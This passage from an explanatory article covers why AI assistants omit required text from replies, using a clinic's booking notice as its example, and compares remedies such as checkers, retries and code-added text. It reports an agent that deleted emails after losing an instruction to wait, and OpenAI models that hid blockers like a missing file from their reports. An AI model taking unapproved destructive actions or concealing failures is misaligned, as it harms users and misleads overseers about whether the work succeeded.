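Before judging the model, the engineer should exclude replies written without the rule in the context. Suppose the harness dropped the rule when summarising the conversation in 30 of the 1,000 bookings, and none of those 30 replies included the notice. The model then omitted the notice in 50 of the 970 bookings where it had the rule, or 5.2%. Because harnesses summarise long conversations, this fault could also produce the pattern in case A.

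Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described a case of this kind on X in February 2026. Yue had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest emails to delete or archive and to take no action until told to. This approach had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

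That instruction restricted the agent's actions, not the form of its replies. The way the software handled the context also caused the failure, so the incident isn't evidence that models forget rules they can still read. Wang and colleagues tested a similar instruction and found both faults.

A harness can avoid losing standing rules in summarisation by keeping them out of the text it summarises and inserting them word for word into every request. It can also check each request for the rules before sending it and, if any are missing, raise an error that ordinary monitoring can detect.

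### What companies and developers report

OpenAI has disclosed that its newest models sometimes leave important information out of their reports. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI substantially reduced the problem by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

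OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", a label that wouldn't suit the clinic's case because the assistant correctly said that it had made the booking. An agent that hides a missing file, by contrast, misleads the user about whether the work succeeded.

The Codex result suggests that an instruction can get a model to include something it would otherwise leave out. The result is less helpful to a clinic whose assistant already has such an instruction but doesn't always follow it.

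OpenAI also says its models are getting better at following complicated instructions. According to TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change*, the company says GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1% of particularly challenging prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. The failure rate therefore fell by about two-fifths, from 37.5% to 21.9%. The article doesn't report how many failures were missing elements, so the clinic can't use these figures to predict its own omission rate.

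TechRadar's reporter asked GPT-6.2 for five dinners on a $65 budget with no dairy or seafood and several other conditions, then asked for one of the meals to be portable and eaten cold. The model changed that meal and kept to the rest of the plan. This is one conversation with one model, as are most reports of failure. A developer's forum complaint about GPT-4o-mini's missing search results describes the symptom usefully, but people rarely post about correct replies, so we can't tell from such threads how common the problem is.

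The omission rate can also change when a company replaces one model with another. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as generally more concise than GPT-5.5, but says GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted responses. A prompt the clinic adjusted for one model may therefore produce replies that are too long or too short with the next. The log should record which model wrote each reply, and the clinic should recount the missing notices after every model change.

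### Asking the model to repair its reply

A harness can run the checker before the patient sees anything. If the notice is missing, the harness sends the model a description of the error and has it write a new reply. The best evidence on this remedy comes from CCTU. Ye and colleagues used a program to give the model detailed feedback on each violation, such as how many times it had called a tool and how many calls the rule allowed. If a final response broke a rule, the model had to rewrite it.

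Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations. None of the other eight models reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%. The table shows how these corrections affected the pass rate for whole test cases when the models reasoned before answering. The first column is the benchmark's strict pass rate, and the second also counts cases where the model broke a rule and then corrected it.

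| Model | Passed with no violations | Passed, counting corrected violations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 24.8% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% | 6.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% | 20.3% | 5.5 |
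| o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 3.7 |

The best model depends on whether the harness has a checker. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules at first, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at repairing its mistakes and finished well ahead.

If the clinic's assistant repaired missing notices at Claude's rate, one retry would reduce the 80 omissions to about 28, compared with 65 at o3's rate. A second retry at Claude's rate would leave about ten if it worked as often as the first, but the replies that the first retry didn't fix are probably harder to repair.

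These rates are only a rough guide to how well models correct missing text, because they cover every kind of violation, including badly formed tool calls, which the models corrected relatively often. Ye and colleagues found more room for improvement in repairs to the final response. But the clinic's request would be very simple. A message such as "Your reply lacks the cancellation sentence and the number C-4471. Send the full reply again with both" leaves the model little to work out, while the models in CCTU often had to change their plan for a long series of tool calls.

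Some models failed to use the feedback because they relied more on their earlier reasoning. In one case, Seed-2.0-Pro received feedback from the program that it had to call certain tools at the same time. The model reasoned that it had already called one of them, so it didn't call it again and never got the information it needed. Reasoning raised the correction rate for four of the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but not for the other five, some of which got worse.

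In other cases, no reply can pass. Ye and colleagues found a draft test case that required the whole reply to be a JSON object and to end with a full stop. A valid JSON object can't end with a full stop, so a model could retry indefinitely without success. Reviewers corrected that case and fixed conflicts and other faults in the instructions for 43 more of the 200 cases. A harness needs a retry limit and a fallback, such as adding the missing text itself or passing the conversation to a member of staff.

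TechRadar's reporter complains that when ChatGPT fixes one omission, it sometimes drops another part of the original instructions. The harness should therefore rerun every check on the new reply, not just the one that failed. It should also turn off the booking tool during the retry, because the model could repeat the whole task and book the patient twice.

The harness has to hold each reply until the checker finishes, so the patient can't watch the text appear word by word, though this hardly matters for a two-line confirmation.

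The system must then decide whether to keep the failed reply in the conversation, where the model may imitate it later. Deleting the reply may also lose the model's stored reasoning. Search Engine Journal reports that from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface discards stored reasoning from earlier in the conversation when it detects that the developer has edited the history. The clinic can do without that reasoning after a simple booking, but an agent partway through a long task might need it.

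### Reminders that produce an empty reply

Restating the rule just before the model writes its reply is simpler than checking and retrying. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may start ending its turn straight after the tool result if the harness always adds user text there. If the harness adds "Remember the cancellation notice" below every booking record, for example, the patient may receive no reply.

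The checker would record an empty reply as a missing notice, so the engineer should count empty replies separately. Otherwise, the clinic might respond to the extra omissions by making the reminder more forceful, which wouldn't remove their cause.

One way to avoid the problem is for the software to return the cancellation sentence in the booking record, in a field called "patient_notice" beside the status and reference number. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, text in a tool result has no authority of its own, so the system prompt should tell the model to end its reply with the contents of that field. The wording is then close to the end of the context, and no user text follows the result. But models in CCTU often lost required elements when they summarised tool results, so the clinic would have to test whether its model copies the field reliably.

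A retry message is less likely to cause an empty reply because it comes after the model's own text rather than directly after a tool result.

### Taking the notice out of the model's hands

The harness can also have the model write the reply in a separate step. After the booking succeeds, the harness sends a new request with the patient's message, the booking record and the rules about the reply, but no tools, so the model only has to write the reply. The model can still omit the notice, and if the harness sends too little of the conversation, the model may miss something else, such as a patient's question about parking.

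A required output field is stricter. The harness could require a JSON object with separate fields for the message, the cancellation sentence and the reference number, and reject any reply missing one. This guarantees that the fields exist, but not that they are correct, since the model could leave one blank or invent a number. The clinic's application also has to display all three. With some open-weight models, the harness should enforce the fields only after the tool call, because enforcing them earlier can make the call impossible.

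If the schema allows only one value for the cancellation sentence, the model has no choice about what to write there, so the clinic might as well have ordinary code add the sentence. When the booking software returns "created", the code takes the reference number from the record and puts it below the model's reply, along with the cancellation sentence. This works whether the model would have omitted the sentence because of a long context, a demanding task, an early stop or a vague rule.

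The code can still go wrong. If the assistant books an appointment and then cancels it in the same turn, a simple version of the code will print a notice for an appointment that no longer exists. A patient who writes in French needs the notice in French. The clinic should also delete the rule from the system prompt, or some replies will contain the notice twice.

The table estimates the cost of each remedy using the GPT-6.2 Astra prices in OpenAI's launch post, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It assumes 2,100 tokens for a request to write the reply, 50 for the reply, and 40 for restating the rule. For the required field, it adds 100 input tokens to describe the format and 20 output tokens for the field names. It ignores any hidden reasoning, which would raise the cost of the two remedies that need an extra request.

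| Remedy | Added cost per 1,000 bookings | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the rule near the reply | $0.32 | Small gains in the one test that isolated a reminder | The model ignores it or returns an empty reply |
| Separate writing step | $18.80 | Helped with workflow graphs, untested on closing lines | The model still omits the notice or lacks part of the conversation |
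| Required output field | $1.60 | Models usually produced valid fields, but few tests checked the contents | A blank field or an invented number |
| Checker with one retry | $1.50 | Models in CCTU corrected 19% to 65% of violations | Between 28 and 65 of the 80 notices still missing |
| Fixed text added by code | None | Doesn't depend on the model | The code runs at the wrong time or repeats the notice |

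The retry is cheap because the harness uses it for only 80 of the 1,000 bookings, while the separate step adds a request to every booking. That step would cost about $3.60 in total if the interface could reuse 2,000 of the input tokens from an earlier request at OpenAI's lower price for cached text. Even at full price, it adds less than two cents per booking. For a clinic, the delay and the work of building and testing the remedy will usually matter more than the price.

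Fixed text is the best choice for this rule because the wording never changes and the number is already in the booking record. It wouldn't suit a rule telling the assistant to mention how the patient should prepare, since the right advice depends on the appointment and on what the patient has said. A checker can't easily judge that kind of reply either. The clinic could have code handle part of that rule, for example by storing standard preparation advice for each type of appointment, and have staff check the rest by reading a sample of replies.
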